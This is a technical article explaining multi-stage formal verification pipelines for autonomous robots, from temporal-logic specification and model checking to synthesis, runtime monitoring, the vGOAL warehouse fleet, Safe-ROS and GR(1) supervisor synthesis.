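# Multi-stage formal pipelines for verified safe autonomous decision-making

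## Stages, models and guarantees: the concepts needed

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a computer system should do and proving that it does so. A multi-stage formal pipeline chains several of them together. One step turns a written requirement into logic, another builds a model of the machine and its surroundings, a third proves something about that model, and later steps turn the result into running code and monitor that code as it runs. Researchers build such pipelines mainly for autonomous systems, which are machines such as driverless cars, drones and warehouse robots that choose their own actions with little human intervention.

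Most published work covers only part of the pipeline. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 181 papers in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* and found that 130 used model checking, in which a program examines every reachable state of a model. Only 31 combined different kinds of formal method.

### Two layers, and the limits of testing

Engineers usually build an autonomous machine in layers. A decision-maker at the top picks among a few discrete actions. A controller below it turns the chosen action into motion, handling continuous quantities such as speed and steering angle. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical driverless car in which a mission planner computes the route, a behavioural planner decides whether to stay in lane or enter an intersection, and a trajectory planner and a controller then drive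 the car.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, argue for verifying decisions separately from motion, rather than modelling both in a hybrid automaton, a state machine whose every state carries its own equations of motion. In their view, analysis of the combined model scales badly as the decisions become more complex, and the decision part is hard to check alone because the possible motions in a state depend on how the machine entered it. When the two are separate, a program can exhaustively check the decision-maker's finite set of choices. Separation also weakens the verified property from "nothing bad ever happens" to "the decision-maker never chooses what it believes to be unsafe". A robot with a broken sensor can satisfy the weaker property and still hit a wall. Dennis and colleagues accept this, and leave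 the effects of each action to a separate analysis of the controller.

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) argues that autonomous systems face too wide a variety of situations to be tested exhaustively. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a car with a planner that drew its path, a safety system that braked hard when the car strayed from the path towards an obstacle, and a limit on how quickly the wheels could be steered at low speed. Each was simple to build. When the car pulled out into a sharp turn facing a concrete barrier, the steering limit made it drift wide, the safety system braked, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit further. The car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. The fault came from an unlucky choice of parameters and appears only in that kind of turn.

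Testing is still very useful. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, cites a study in which even a crude simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test, although those bugs were already known.

### The stages

| Stage | Takes in | Computes | Hands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | a requirement in ordinary language | a translation into logic | a formula that a program can check |
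| Modelling | designs, code, knowledge of the surroundings | the possible states and the steps between them | a model of the machine and its environment |
| Abstraction | a detailed model, often with infinitely many states | a grouping of the states into finitely many classes | a smaller model, with a claim that it covers the behaviours of the larger one |
| Verification | a model and a formula | whether every behaviour of the model satisfies the formula | a proof or a counterexample |
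| Synthesis | a model with open choices, and a formula | choices that make the formula true | a controller, or evidence that none exists |
| Code generation | a controller or monitor in a high-level language | a translation into a programming language | code, ideally with a proof that it matches its source |
| Runtime monitoring | sensor data and the conditions of the proof | whether the conditions still hold | an alarm, or a switch to a fallback controller |

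Few pipelines contain all seven, and they often use either verification or synthesis rather than both. A NASA tool chain covers the first half. In *Design, Formalization, and Verification of Decision Making for Intelligent Systems*, Hejase, Katis and Mavridou write requirements for a team of rovers in a restricted form of English, which the tool FRET translates into temporal logic. CoCoSim then attaches the formulas to a model of the decision-maker and passes both to a model checker, which returns either a proof that the requirement holds or an execution that violates it.

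### A robot in a corridor

A small example can illustrate every stage. A robot carries parcels along a corridor of four cells, from a charger in cell 1 to a drop-off point in cell 4. It must keep delivering parcels, and its battery must never run out away from the charger.

The real robot has a position in metres and a battery voltage. Abstraction rounds these to a cell *c* from 1 to 4 and a battery level *b* from 0 to 6, which makes 28 states. Moving to a neighbouring cell or waiting lowers the battery level by one. The robot can charge only in cell 1, and charging restores the level to 6. At level 0 the robot can only charge.

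This model is a transition system. It consists of a set of states, some of them initial; a set of actions; a relation that specifies which states each action can lead to from a given state; and labels that record the basic facts true in each state. An action may have several possible next states, which lets modellers represent whatever the machine does not control, such as the movements of other vehicles.

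The two halves of the requirement differ in kind. "Never flat away from the charger" is a safety property, and a finite run is enough to break it. "Keep delivering" is a liveness property. However long the robot has dawdled, it could still deliver later, so no finite run settles the matter. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for properties of single runs, expresses both, with G for "always" and F for "eventually":

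$$G\,\neg(b = 0 \land c \neq 1) \qquad\qquad G\,F\,(c = 4)$$

The left formula means "always, it is not the case that the battery is empty and the robot is outside cell 1". The right one means "always, the robot will eventually be in cell 4", so the robot must visit cell 4 again and again.

Now suppose a programmer writes this rule: drive to cell 4, unload there until the battery falls to 2, then drive home. A model checker follows the rule from the start and returns a counterexample, here as pairs of cell and battery level:

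(1,6) → (2,5) → (3,4) → (4,3) → (4,2) → (3,1) → (2,0)

The robot stops one cell short of the charger. A threshold of 2 is enough from cells 2 and 3, so a tester who tried only those cells would have seen nothing wrong.

To check a safety property, the checker only has to look for a reachable bad state. For LTL in general, it builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the formula, advances it in step with the model, and searches for a run that both allow. A liveness violation appears as a loop, such as one that never passes through cell 4. Large models are difficult to check because the number of states multiplies with every added component, a problem known as state explosion.

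The method has found errors in real vehicles. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues report on Alice, a driverless car from the California Institute of Technology, whose driving software handled remote commands to pause, run or shut down. The model checker Spin showed that if a pause command arrived mid-cycle and a run command followed at once, an early version of the software never processed the pause and the car drove on. The team had the software queue the commands and process them one by one.

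Synthesis computes a rule, so nobody has to write one by hand. For the corridor, the algorithm starts by removing the three bad states, those with an empty battery in cells 2, 3 and 4. It then repeatedly removes every state from which all actions lead to a removed state. This removes (3,1) and (4,1) first, then (4,2), after which no more states qualify. The 22 remaining states are exactly those in which the battery level is at least the number of steps to the charger, *b* ≥ *c* − 1. Any rule that keeps the robot in these states is safe. For the liveness half, the algorithm searches these states for a loop through cell 4 and finds one with seven steps: three moves out, three moves back and one charge. The corrected rule is to charge fully in cell 1, then move right whenever the remaining battery would still cover the trip back to the charger, and otherwise move left. The robot now leaves cell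 4 at level 3, so it has to unload as soon as it arrives.

A second logic, computation tree logic (CTL), describes branching possible futures. The CTL formula $AG\,EF\,(c = 1)$ means "from every state the robot can reach, some continuation leads back to cell 1". The formula is false for the corridor if the robot may take any action, but true once a rule confines the robot to the 22 states.

### When an action can fail

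The model so far assumes that every command works. If the wheels sometimes slip, it needs probabilities. A Markov chain is a transition system in which each state has a fixed probability for every next state, whatever happened before. In a Markov decision process, an agent also picks an action in each state, and the action determines the probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid whose command "east" works with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. If a strategy chooses actions based only on the current state, following it turns the decision process into a Markov chain.

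Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces "some continuation" with a bound on probability. The formula

$$P_{\geq 0.99}\,[\,F^{\leq 5}\,(c = 1)\,]$$

reads "with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches cell 1 within five steps". To verify it on a Markov decision process is to show that it holds under every strategy. To synthesise is to find one strategy that makes it true.

Suppose now that one move in ten fails in the corridor, so that the robot stays put but still loses a unit of battery. The rule was proved safe in the previous model, but in the new one, a robot in cell 4 with three units left and three cells to cross gets home with probability 0.9³, about 0.73. No better rule would help at that point, but a larger battery would. With five units left at cell 4, the probability is 0.991 and the formula holds. The first proof was correct, but it relied on a false environment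 assumption, that wheels never slip.

### What survives the passage between models

A pipeline uses several models of the same machine, so it has to carry guarantees from one model to another. The basic tool for this is refinement. System B refines system A if every behaviour of B is also a behaviour of A. Refinement therefore preserves safety, because if no behaviour of A reaches a bad state, no behaviour of B can either. The same holds over any number of successive refinements.

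Liveness does not pass in the same way. Two lines are enough to show it:

- A: deliver, deliver, deliver, and so on for ever.
- B: nothing.

Refinement of this kind compares finite runs as well as infinite ones. A run that has not yet taken its first step is a behaviour of A and the only behaviour of B, so B refines A even though B never delivers anything. Boiten (2011), in *Perspicuity and Granularity in Refinement*, notes that a system in which no operation is ever possible is an acceptable refinement in this sense. One remedy is to require also that the concrete system can do whatever the abstract one can do in a given state. Attie (2008), in *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems*, develops another, which marks certain runs as live and requires every live run of the concrete system to match a live run of the abstract one.

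The gap matters in practice because checking refinement can miss small coding errors. Suppose a programmer types "greater than" instead of "at least" when coding the corridor rule. In cell 3 with four units, the robot then turns round instead of making the last move, recharges and tries again, forever. The code still refines the safe model because the robot never leaves the 22 safe states, but the robot never delivers a parcel.

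Bisimulation is stricter and detects the error. It is a relation between the states of two systems. If two states are related, then for each step either system can take, the other can take a step with the same visible effect, and the resulting states are also related. In state (3,4), the rule moves right and the code moves left, so no such relation exists.

Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, use the idea to check generated code. Copilot, a NASA tool, translates monitors from a high-level language into C, and their verifier produces a separate proof for each program. Their example thermostat averages the last five temperatures, turning the heating on below 18 degrees and off above 21. The source program treats the temperatures as an endless stream, while the C program keeps five of them in a small array that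 it overwrites in rotation. Two states are related if the array holds the current five values of the stream. The verifier uses five small proofs to show that the programs start in related states. It uses 44 more to show that one step from any two related states leads to related states and switches the heating in the same way. By induction, the programs agree at every step. The work took just under a year and uncovered several bugs in the code generator. In one, the C sign function returned 1 for an input of 0, where the source language requires 0.

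Contracts carry guarantees sideways, between components that run together. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (*A*, *G*). A component fulfils it if the component delivers *G* in every environment that satisfies *A*, and outside *A* it owes nothing. In the corridor, the decision-maker assumes that each move succeeds and costs at most one unit, and guarantees that it never orders a move that would leave too little charge for the way home. The motor controller assumes a clear corridor, and guarantees the successful move at that price. Neither alone keeps the robot from running flat. For two contracts whose guarantees already include every behaviour outside their assumptions, *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the contract of the whole as

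$$G = G_1 \cap G_2, \qquad A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \overline{(G_1 \cap G_2)}$$

where the letters stand for sets of behaviours and the bar for everything outside a set. The whole delivers both guarantees, and it need not assume from outside what one part already supplies to the other. What remains for the robot is the clear corridor. Engineers can also replace a component without redoing the proof, as long as the new one assumes no more and guarantees no less.

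### From the model to the machine

Every such proof has a trusted base, which is the set of tools, translations and assumptions that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. Scott and colleagues say they trust the C compiler, the software that gives mathematical meaning to the compiled code, and their own encoding of the source language. They also assume that functions written by others, which a monitor calls in an alarm, do not overwrite the monitor's memory. The proof covers code compiled without optimisation, so a user who turns optimisation on must also trust the compiler's optimisations.

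The largest item is usually the model itself. A proof applies to a model, and the claim that the model resembles the world needs separate evidence. Luckcuck calls the difference between the two the reality gap. Leahy and colleagues add that designers cannot model aspects of an environment they do not know about.

A runtime monitor can narrow the gap. For the corridor robot, it would compare the predicted cell and battery level with the measured ones after every step, and raise an alarm if a move used two units of battery. As Leahy and colleagues point out, a monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but it cannot choose between braking earlier, stopping altogether and driving only in easier conditions. "Drive home" is a sound fallback for the corridor robot only if the alarm comes while the battery still has enough charge to get there.

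Monitoring can also measure how well a model fits. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) does this for the path-following controller in Autoware, an open-source driving platform. The control code was too intricate to verify directly, so Ishii proved safety and liveness for a simpler model in which the controller may pick any curvature and acceleration within certain bounds. Ishii then recorded Autoware driving in two simulators to check whether its signals stayed within those bounds. The simulated cars reached their targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed. The proof covers every run of the model, but the evidence that Autoware behaves like the model comes only from the recorded simulations.

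## Warehouse robots programmed and model-checked with vGOAL

The corridor robot had 28 states, but a model of three robots sharing a warehouse can have more than 45,000, even if it records little beyond each robot's location, battery level and current errand. Yi Yang and Tom Holvoet of KU Leuven built a pipeline for such a fleet around vGOAL, a language in which a developer describes each robot by its beliefs, its goals and the rules that lead from these to actions. They derived vGOAL from GOAL, one of several agent programming languages that work this way.

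The pipeline has three stages. The developer first writes a specification in vGOAL. Before the robots start, a translator turns the specification into a finite model, which a model checker examines. An interpreter then runs the same specification in the warehouse, deriving decisions from live sensor data and checking each one for safety before sending it to a robot.

In *Verifiably Safe Decision-Making for Autonomous Systems*, Yang (2023) calls a decision-maker safe if it does not deliberately pursue unsafe behaviour, given its beliefs and goals. Dennis and colleagues proposed this weaker kind of safety, and they connect it to the practical question of whether the program would make the same decision as a human operator with the same sensor readings.

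### The specification

The warehouse floor has nine areas. Three robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations, P3 and P4, to a drop-off station, P2. They charge at P6, P7 and P8, wait at P5 and must stay out of P9. P1 is the rest of the floor. A robot needs permission to enter any area from P2 to P8, and a fourth agent, which has no physical body, grants it.

*vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet) defines most of the parts of a specification, and *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) adds the last two.

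| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Agents | each agent's name, beliefs, list of goals, and messages sent and received |
| Knowledge | general facts and rules, such as "a charging error is fatal" |
| Constraints | which actions or messages would bring a goal closer |
| Actions | when an action is possible |
| Messages | when to send a message, such as a request for permission to enter an area |
| Events | how to react to messages, and when to adopt or drop a goal |
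| Effects | how an action changes beliefs |
| Domains | the finite range of values for each variable |
| Probabilities | how likely each action is to succeed |
| Safety | the properties that must hold in every state |

One of the event rules, in logical notation, is

$$\exists x,w,p:\ \textit{goal-on}(w,2) \land \textit{on}(w,p) \land \textit{at}(x) \rightarrow \textit{adopt at}(p)$$

If a robot has the goal of getting workpiece *w* to P2, and *w* is now at *p*, the robot adopts the subgoal of being at *p*. Other rules then make it request permission to enter *p* before driving there.

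vGOAL requires every variable to have a quantifier and a finite domain, and no fact may depend on its own absence. Under these conditions, each set of rules has a minimal model, the smallest set of facts that satisfies all the rules. In every reasoning cycle, the interpreter computes five minimal models for each agent: what is true now, what would serve the current goal, which actions are possible, which messages to send, and how to react to the messages received.

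The warehouse's two safety requirements are that the battery level must be 1 or 2 and that the robot must not be in P9. In Yang and Holvoet's printed specification, the list of safety properties includes robots A1 and A2 but omits A3. This may only be a slip in the printed version, but no model checker would detect it, because model checkers examine only the listed properties.

### Running the rules

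The interpreter communicates with the robots through ROS (Robot Operating System), widely used software that connects a robot's sensors, planners and motors. Yang and Holvoet (2022), in *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS*, designed the safety check as a simple lookup. Working out a decision already produces the set of facts true in a state, so the interpreter only checks whether the safety properties are among them. Unlike model checking, which covers all states without live data, this check uses live data to examine one state at a time.

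The developer also writes the error handling as rules. After a failed docking, pick-up or drop-off, a robot abandons its current delivery and goes to the waiting point. After a fatal error, the other robots take over its remaining deliveries. The conference slides for *vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2023) report more than 100 runs of six to eight minutes, with new sensor data every half-second. Most updates repeated the previous one and required no new decision.

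### Building the model

The translator starts from a single state, which holds the beliefs and current goal of every agent, and then explores:

1. For each new state, it runs the interpreter's decision procedure for every agent. This gives the agent's possible actions and their possible outcomes, including failures.
2. It combines the agents' outcomes in every possible way. If each of three robots can succeed or fail, the state has eight possible successors.
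3. It adds the successors to the model and explores them in turn. A state in which no agent has any goals left is final.

The process ends when every remaining state is final or already explored. If the translator reaches a state again, it reuses the stored successors and adjusts only the goals.

A state records each robot's current delivery, but not the deliveries queued behind it. This keeps the model small, though it can add runs that no real robot would take. Suppose a robot has to deliver from P3, then P4, then P3 again, and has the same beliefs just before its first and last drop-offs. These two moments are then a single state, so the model contains a run that ends after the first delivery. Extra runs cannot hide a safety violation, but they could mislead someone who asks whether the robots can finish their work.

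The model checker NuSMV needs only the transition system to check CTL properties, but PRISM and Storm also need probabilities to check PCTL properties. A second algorithm multiplies the success probabilities of the actions in each transition, using 1 where the specification gives none. It then divides each product by the total for its state, so that the probabilities leaving the state sum to 1. The result is a Markov chain, which treats a robot's choices as random. If a robot can do either of two things and neither has a stated probability, each gets a probability of one half, whereas a Markov decision process would leave the choice open.

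Yang and Holvoet prove by hand that the transition system is bisimilar to the one that vGOAL's semantics defines. The proof is by induction along a run, and the case for a new state is short because the translator computes the successors with the interpreter's own implementation of the semantics. The proof therefore relies on that implementation being correct.

A programming error there would affect both the robots and the model. If the error produces wrong moves, the model contains them too, so the model checker can still find the harm they do. An error in deriving facts is worse, because if the procedure wrongly concluded that a low battery was safe, both the model checker and the runtime check would accept the state.

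### Checking the interpreter

In 2022, Yang and Holvoet planned to prove the implementation of the vGOAL interpreter correct, but two years later they judged that a proof about thousands of lines of code would take a huge effort. In *Enhancing Confidence of the vGOAL Interpreter Using SAT Solving* (2024), they check the interpreter's results instead. Whenever the interpreter computes a minimal model, an added component encodes the rules and the result as a formula of true-or-false variables. A SAT solver then searches for values that make the formula true, and the interpreter halts if none exist. The check added at most 0.06 seconds per decision and raised no alarm in three experiments. It does not cover the exchange of messages or the step that removes variables from the rules.

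The encoding is wrong as printed. It turns the rule "*a* and *b* together imply *e*" into "*a* implies *e*" and "*b* implies *e*", which is a stronger claim. In the first worked example, the resulting formula requires *d* or *f* to be true and both to be false. No values can satisfy it, although the paper lists some as doing so. A component built this way would halt the robots as soon as a rule had one condition true and its conclusion false. Since the robots never halted for this reason, the code probably differs from the printed algorithm.

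*Bridging the Semantic Gap in vGOAL for Verifiable Autonomous Decision-Making* (Yang and Holvoet, 2025) reported a more serious problem outside the shared code. The interpreter moved to the next state and made new decisions as soon as one robot finished its action, while the model waited until all the robots had finished.

In the example, two robots head for the same place by different routes. The robot that asks first gets permission, and Robot 1 has priority if both ask at once. In the model, both robots always finish the first leg together, so Robot 1 always gets permission first, but in the warehouse Robot 2 gets it first if it is faster. The model has no run in which this happens, so a proof about the model does not cover it. The bisimulation theorem relates the model to a written semantics, but the program that moved the robots followed a different schedule.

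Yang and Holvoet changed the interpreter so that it also waits for every robot. They expected that making the model follow the old interpreter instead would increase the number of states exponentially. Waiting delays the other robots when one has a long drive, so Yang and Holvoet divided the open floor into nine areas to split long drives into short ones. On the longest run, driving time fell from 26 units to 17. The model grew from 1,186 to 2,635 states, and model checking time rose from 41 to 219 seconds. Both driving times come from the new interpreter, so they do not measure how much slower it is than the old one.

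### How fast the model grows

Yang and Holvoet used a laptop with 16 GB of memory to measure state explosion in the warehouse. The table gives some of their results. Each delivery is listed by the station where the robot must fetch a workpiece, and semicolons separate different robots' deliveries.

| Deliveries | States | Building the model (s) | Checking with NuSMV (s) | Checking with Storm (s) |
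|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3; P3; P3 | 1,799 | 90 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| P3; P4; P3 | 3,338 | 213 | 4.8 | 13 |
| P3, P4; P4, P3; P3, P4 | 22,572 | 6,320 | 225 | 348 |
| P3, P3, P3; P4, P4, P4; P3, P3, P3 | 22,652 | 6,408 | 220 | 322 |
| P3, P4, P3; P4, P3, P3; P3, P4, P3 | 45,743 | 25,023 | 1,461 | 2,153 |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of states grows about 25-fold, the time to build the model 277-fold and the NuSMV time 860-fold. The whole process takes about a minute and a half for the top row and more than seven hours for the bottom. The number of robots matters even more, since a single robot with the deliveries P3, P4 and P3 has only 142 states.

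The number of states depends on the variety of deliveries as well as how many there are. The last two rows both have three deliveries per robot, but the one with mixed deliveries has twice as many states. Repeating the same delivery adds fewer states each time. When the three robots fetch only from P3, P4 and P3 respectively, the model has 3,338 states with one delivery each, 16,139 with two and 22,652 with three. A state does not record how many deliveries remain, so later repetitions mostly lead back to states already in the model.

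The bottleneck is building the model rather than checking it. Yang and Holvoet (2025) write in *Efficient Model Checking with Semantically-Equivalent Models for vGOAL* that modern model checkers can handle hundreds of millions of states. In the largest case, building the model took 94 percent of the time, as the translator ran the rules for one state after another. The 2025 paper reduces this time by storing more intermediate results, so that the effort grows with the number of states rather than with the number of states times the number of goals. It also finds that the number of states levels off as the robots receive more goals.

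### A quick search for errors

Yang and Holvoet also check a set of smaller models to avoid the seven-hour run. For the largest case, they build one model for each robot alone with its list of deliveries, and eight models of all three robots with a single delivery each, one for every combination of P3 and P4. They report a total of 24,355 states, although the rows of their table add up to 23,955. The search takes about 1,500 seconds, roughly an eighteenth of the full time.

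The theorem states that an error in any of these models shows that the specification is unsound, but an unsound specification could still pass all eleven small models. For example, a faulty rule might let a robot keep its current station until it has permission for the next one. If one robot has just delivered at P2 and needs to return to P3, while another has loaded at P3 and needs to enter P2, each waits for the other forever and the warehouse comes to a halt. The small models could miss this deadlock because a robot on its own never encounters it, and a robot with only one delivery never leaves P2 for a pick-up station.

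### Two formulas for an error-free run

Yang and Holvoet wanted to check that some run reaches a final state without any error on the way. They wrote this requirement once in CTL and once in PCTL, and treated the two as equivalent in order to compare the speed of NuSMV and Storm. With *ok* for "no error in this state" and *done* for "final state", the formulas are

$$EG\,(\textit{ok} \rightarrow EF\,\textit{done}) \qquad\qquad P_{>0}\,[\,\textit{ok}\ U\ (\textit{ok} \land \textit{done})\,]$$

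The CTL formula on the left means "there is a run on which every error-free state has some continuation that reaches a final state". The PCTL formula on the right, where U stands for "until", means "with a probability above zero, the system stays free of errors until it reaches an error-free final state".

A system with three states is enough to separate them:

start → docking error → done

The CTL formula holds because a final state is reachable from the start, the implication is true in the error state, where *ok* is false, and the last state is already final. The PCTL formula fails because the only run passes through an error, so the probability of an error-free run is zero.

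In the warehouse, the difference could matter a good deal. A robot that fails to dock abandons its delivery, and a state is final when no agent has any goals left. The CTL formula could therefore be true of a warehouse in which every docking attempt fails and the robots give up one delivery after another. A CTL formula that matches the intent is

$$E\,[\,\textit{ok}\ U\ (\textit{ok} \land \textit{done})\,]$$

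Comparing results on a working warehouse would not expose the mistake, because both of the original formulas are true whenever an error-free run exists. Their truth values differ only when no such run exists, which is the case the check was meant to catch.

Even the PCTL formula is weak, since it holds whether the robots succeed 99 times in 100 or once in a million. PCTL can express a higher threshold, but the result would then depend on the success probabilities in the specification and on how the translator converts choices into probabilities. The paper's safety formulas do not have this problem. On a finite Markov chain, "always safe on every run" and "always safe with probability 1" are equivalent, because any violation occurs after finitely many steps and so has positive probability.

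### Other ways to check an agent program

Researchers had been model checking agent programs for two decades before vGOAL. The main choice is whether to translate the program into a model or explore the program itself. In 2003, a group translated a restricted form of AgentSpeak, another agent language, into the input language of the model checker Spin. Yang and Holvoet object that this approach verifies an abstract version of the system rather than its implementation, and that the translation is hard to follow.

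AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) checks the agent program directly by running it in a modified Java virtual machine that tries every possible execution. This avoids a separate model that could differ from the program, but it is slow. Yang and Holvoet cite a property that took 65 seconds to verify in Spin and nine hours in AJPF. In *Two-stage agent program verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2018) used AJPF to explore the program and export the resulting model, then checked the properties in Spin or PRISM. PRISM can also check probabilistic properties. According to Yang and Holvoet, the largest example in that work had 408 states.

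vGOAL falls between the two routes. Its translator runs the real decision procedure, as AJPF does, but places it inside a separate loop that decides when a new state begins. The 2025 discrepancy arose in that loop. The vGOAL experiments involve far larger models than the 408-state example, but Yang and Holvoet left a direct comparison with AJPF for future work. The published times therefore do not show how much faster vGOAL would be on the same program.

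### Safe-ROS: verifying only the emergency stop

A pipeline can also leave the main decision-maker unverified and add a small verified program that overrules it. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) does this for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. Standard ROS software plans the route and drives the robot. A separate agent, written in the agent language Gwendolen, monitors distances measured by a laser scanner. Its only plan is to stop the robot when an obstacle is too close.

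The original requirement was that the robot must stop immediately when an obstacle is within five centimetres. The team wrote it in FRET, the restricted-English tool in the NASA tool chain, which produced the LTL formula

$$G\,(\textit{too-close} \rightarrow F\,\textit{stopped})$$

The formula uses "eventually" instead of "immediately" because AJPF cannot express explicit timing, so a robot that stops after hitting the wall satisfies it. AJPF checked a still weaker version about the agent's beliefs, which requires that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. The agent's plan itself adds the second belief right after ordering the stop, so the property would hold even if the brakes failed.

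The published test environment simulates the sensors by generating the belief "stopped" at random, but the printed code never generates "too close". If the full code doesn't either, the property's condition never arises, and the property is true of any agent, even one with no plan. The CTL formula for the warehouse has the same problem, as it contains an implication that holds because its condition is false.

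A second proof concerns the ROS program that passes driving commands to the motors. Benjumea and colleagues modelled it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They proved that the model outputs zero speed after a stop request and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. The robot runs Python code, and the proof does not show that this code matches the model.

Benjumea and colleagues also tested the whole system. In simulation, the agent repeatedly stopped the robot because the standard planner steered too close to walls, even after they had adjusted its settings. In a laboratory, they moved cones and barrels while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. The planner and the safety agent shared a computer and a laser scanner, so a single fault could disable both. They intend to separate the two in a final version.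 They also point out that a stopped robot is not necessarily safe, since it may have stopped next to a hazard.

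## Robot supervisors synthesised from temporal logic

People wrote the decision rules for the robots in the warehouse and the nuclear store. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete pipeline that synthesises such rules for supervisors. A supervisor is a program that chooses which of a robot's capabilities to start next, such as driving to a room, grasping an object or planning a flight path, and how to respond when one fails. The pipeline takes a list of capabilities, a starting situation and a goal, and produces a state machine that runs a robot through ROS 2, the current version of ROS.

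In 2006, Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar found an efficient way to synthesise controllers from a fragment of linear temporal logic. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (2009), Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas applied it to robot missions such as searching a set of rooms. They divided the floor into cells, synthesised an automaton that picks the next cell from the sensor readings, and used continuous controllers to drive the robot from one cell to the next. They assumed perfect sensors, and their guarantee holds only if the environment satisfies the stated assumptions.

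### A game against the environment

The fragment is generalised reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). A specification in GR(1) lists assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the robot. Both lists cover how a run starts, what may happen from one step to the next, and what must happen again and again. The recurring parts form an implication:

$$(GF\,a_1 \land \dots \land GF\,a_m) \rightarrow (GF\,g_1 \land \dots \land GF\,g_n)$$

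If the environment repeatedly satisfies the assumptions *a*, the robot must repeatedly achieve the goals *g*. This fragment of LTL cannot directly express that something becomes true at some unknown time and then stays true, but Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that it can express most of the robot tasks they encountered. The restriction avoids the doubly exponential complexity of synthesis from full LTL.

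The corridor robot illustrates the algorithm. This example leaves out the robot's battery and adds a door between cells 2 and 3, which gives eight states: four cells, each with the door open or closed. In every step, the environment first opens the door, closes it or leaves it as it is, and the robot then waits or moves to a neighbouring cell. The robot can pass between cells 2 and 3 only if the door is open. The door cannot move while the robot is in cell 2, because the robot blocks it. The robot's task is to visit cells 1 and 4 again and again.

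Suppose first that the specification makes no assumptions about the environment. The algorithm starts with all eight states and keeps those from which the robot can force a visit to cell 4 and can also force a visit to cell 1. From cells 3 and 4, the robot may never get back to cell 1, because the door may stay closed. For the same reason, it may never get to cell 4 from cell 1, or from cell 2 with the door closed. That leaves only cell 2 with the door open. In the next round, the robot must be able to reach each end of the corridor in a state that the algorithm has kept. No such state remains at either end, so the algorithm removes the last state too.

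A specification is realizable if the robot has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the environment does. The corridor specification is unrealizable because the environment has a counter-strategy, which is to keep the door closed. The algorithm in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) analyses the counter-strategy and proposes assumptions that rule it out. For the corridor, an obvious candidate is that the door is open infinitely often.

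With this assumption, the robot may also wait while the door is closed, because a door that stays closed for ever breaks the environment's promise. All eight states now survive and the specification is realizable. Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, write the set of winning states as

$$W = \nu Z.\ \bigwedge_{j}\ \mu Y.\ \bigvee_{i}\ \nu X.\ \mathrm{EnfPre}\big((g_j \land Z') \lor Y' \lor (\neg a_i \land X')\big)$$

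EnfPre is the set of states from which the robot can answer every environment move with a step of the kind in brackets, and a prime marks the state after the step. The step must reach goal $g_j$ in a state that is still winning, bring the robot closer to that goal, or wait while assumption $a_i$ remains unfulfilled. The symbol ν means starting with all states and removing those that fail, as in the corridor, while μ means starting with none and adding those that succeed. According to *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025), the three nested loops need only a quadratic number of EnfPre computations.

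### Winning without doing the job

The algorithm's strategy is for the robot to drive up to the door if it is closed, stop in cell 2 and stay there for ever. The door cannot move while the robot is in the way, so it never opens. This violates the assumption about the environment, so the robot no longer has to visit anything. A sensible strategy would be to wait in cell 1 until the door opened, then go through to cell 4.

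This strategy satisfies the specification, and the algorithm is biased towards it because, when extracting a strategy, it gives priority to steps it found early in the computation. When it searches for ways to reach cell 4, it adds the state in front of the closed door to the winning set in the first round and adds cell 1 only later.

The door example is adapted from Ehlers and colleagues, and real tools produce the same behaviour. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) ran slugs, the synthesis tool that Conner and colleagues also use, on a maze of six cells. The robot had to keep visiting two corners, and the specification assumed that a second robot would keep visiting the other two. The synthesised robot either drove into one of the second robot's corners and stayed there, or parked in the only passage. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*,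 Maoz and Ringert call a specification non-well-separated if it lets the robot force the environment to break an assumption, and they found that this problem was common in a study of 79 specifications.

One remedy is to change the algorithm so that the environment can always still satisfy the assumptions made about it. In the corridor, the robot would then back away from the closed door and wait in cell 1. Ehlers and colleagues achieve this by adding conditions to the formula for *W*. On a maze of 32 by 32 cells, their change raised the time to solve the game from 24.5 to 454.5 seconds. Majumdar and colleagues use a fourth nested loop and show that the worst-case complexity remains quadratic. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert propose a similar method in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*. A designer cannot get the same effect by adding another LTL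 formula, because the requirement concerns what could still happen, whereas an LTL formula describes only what does happen in a single run.

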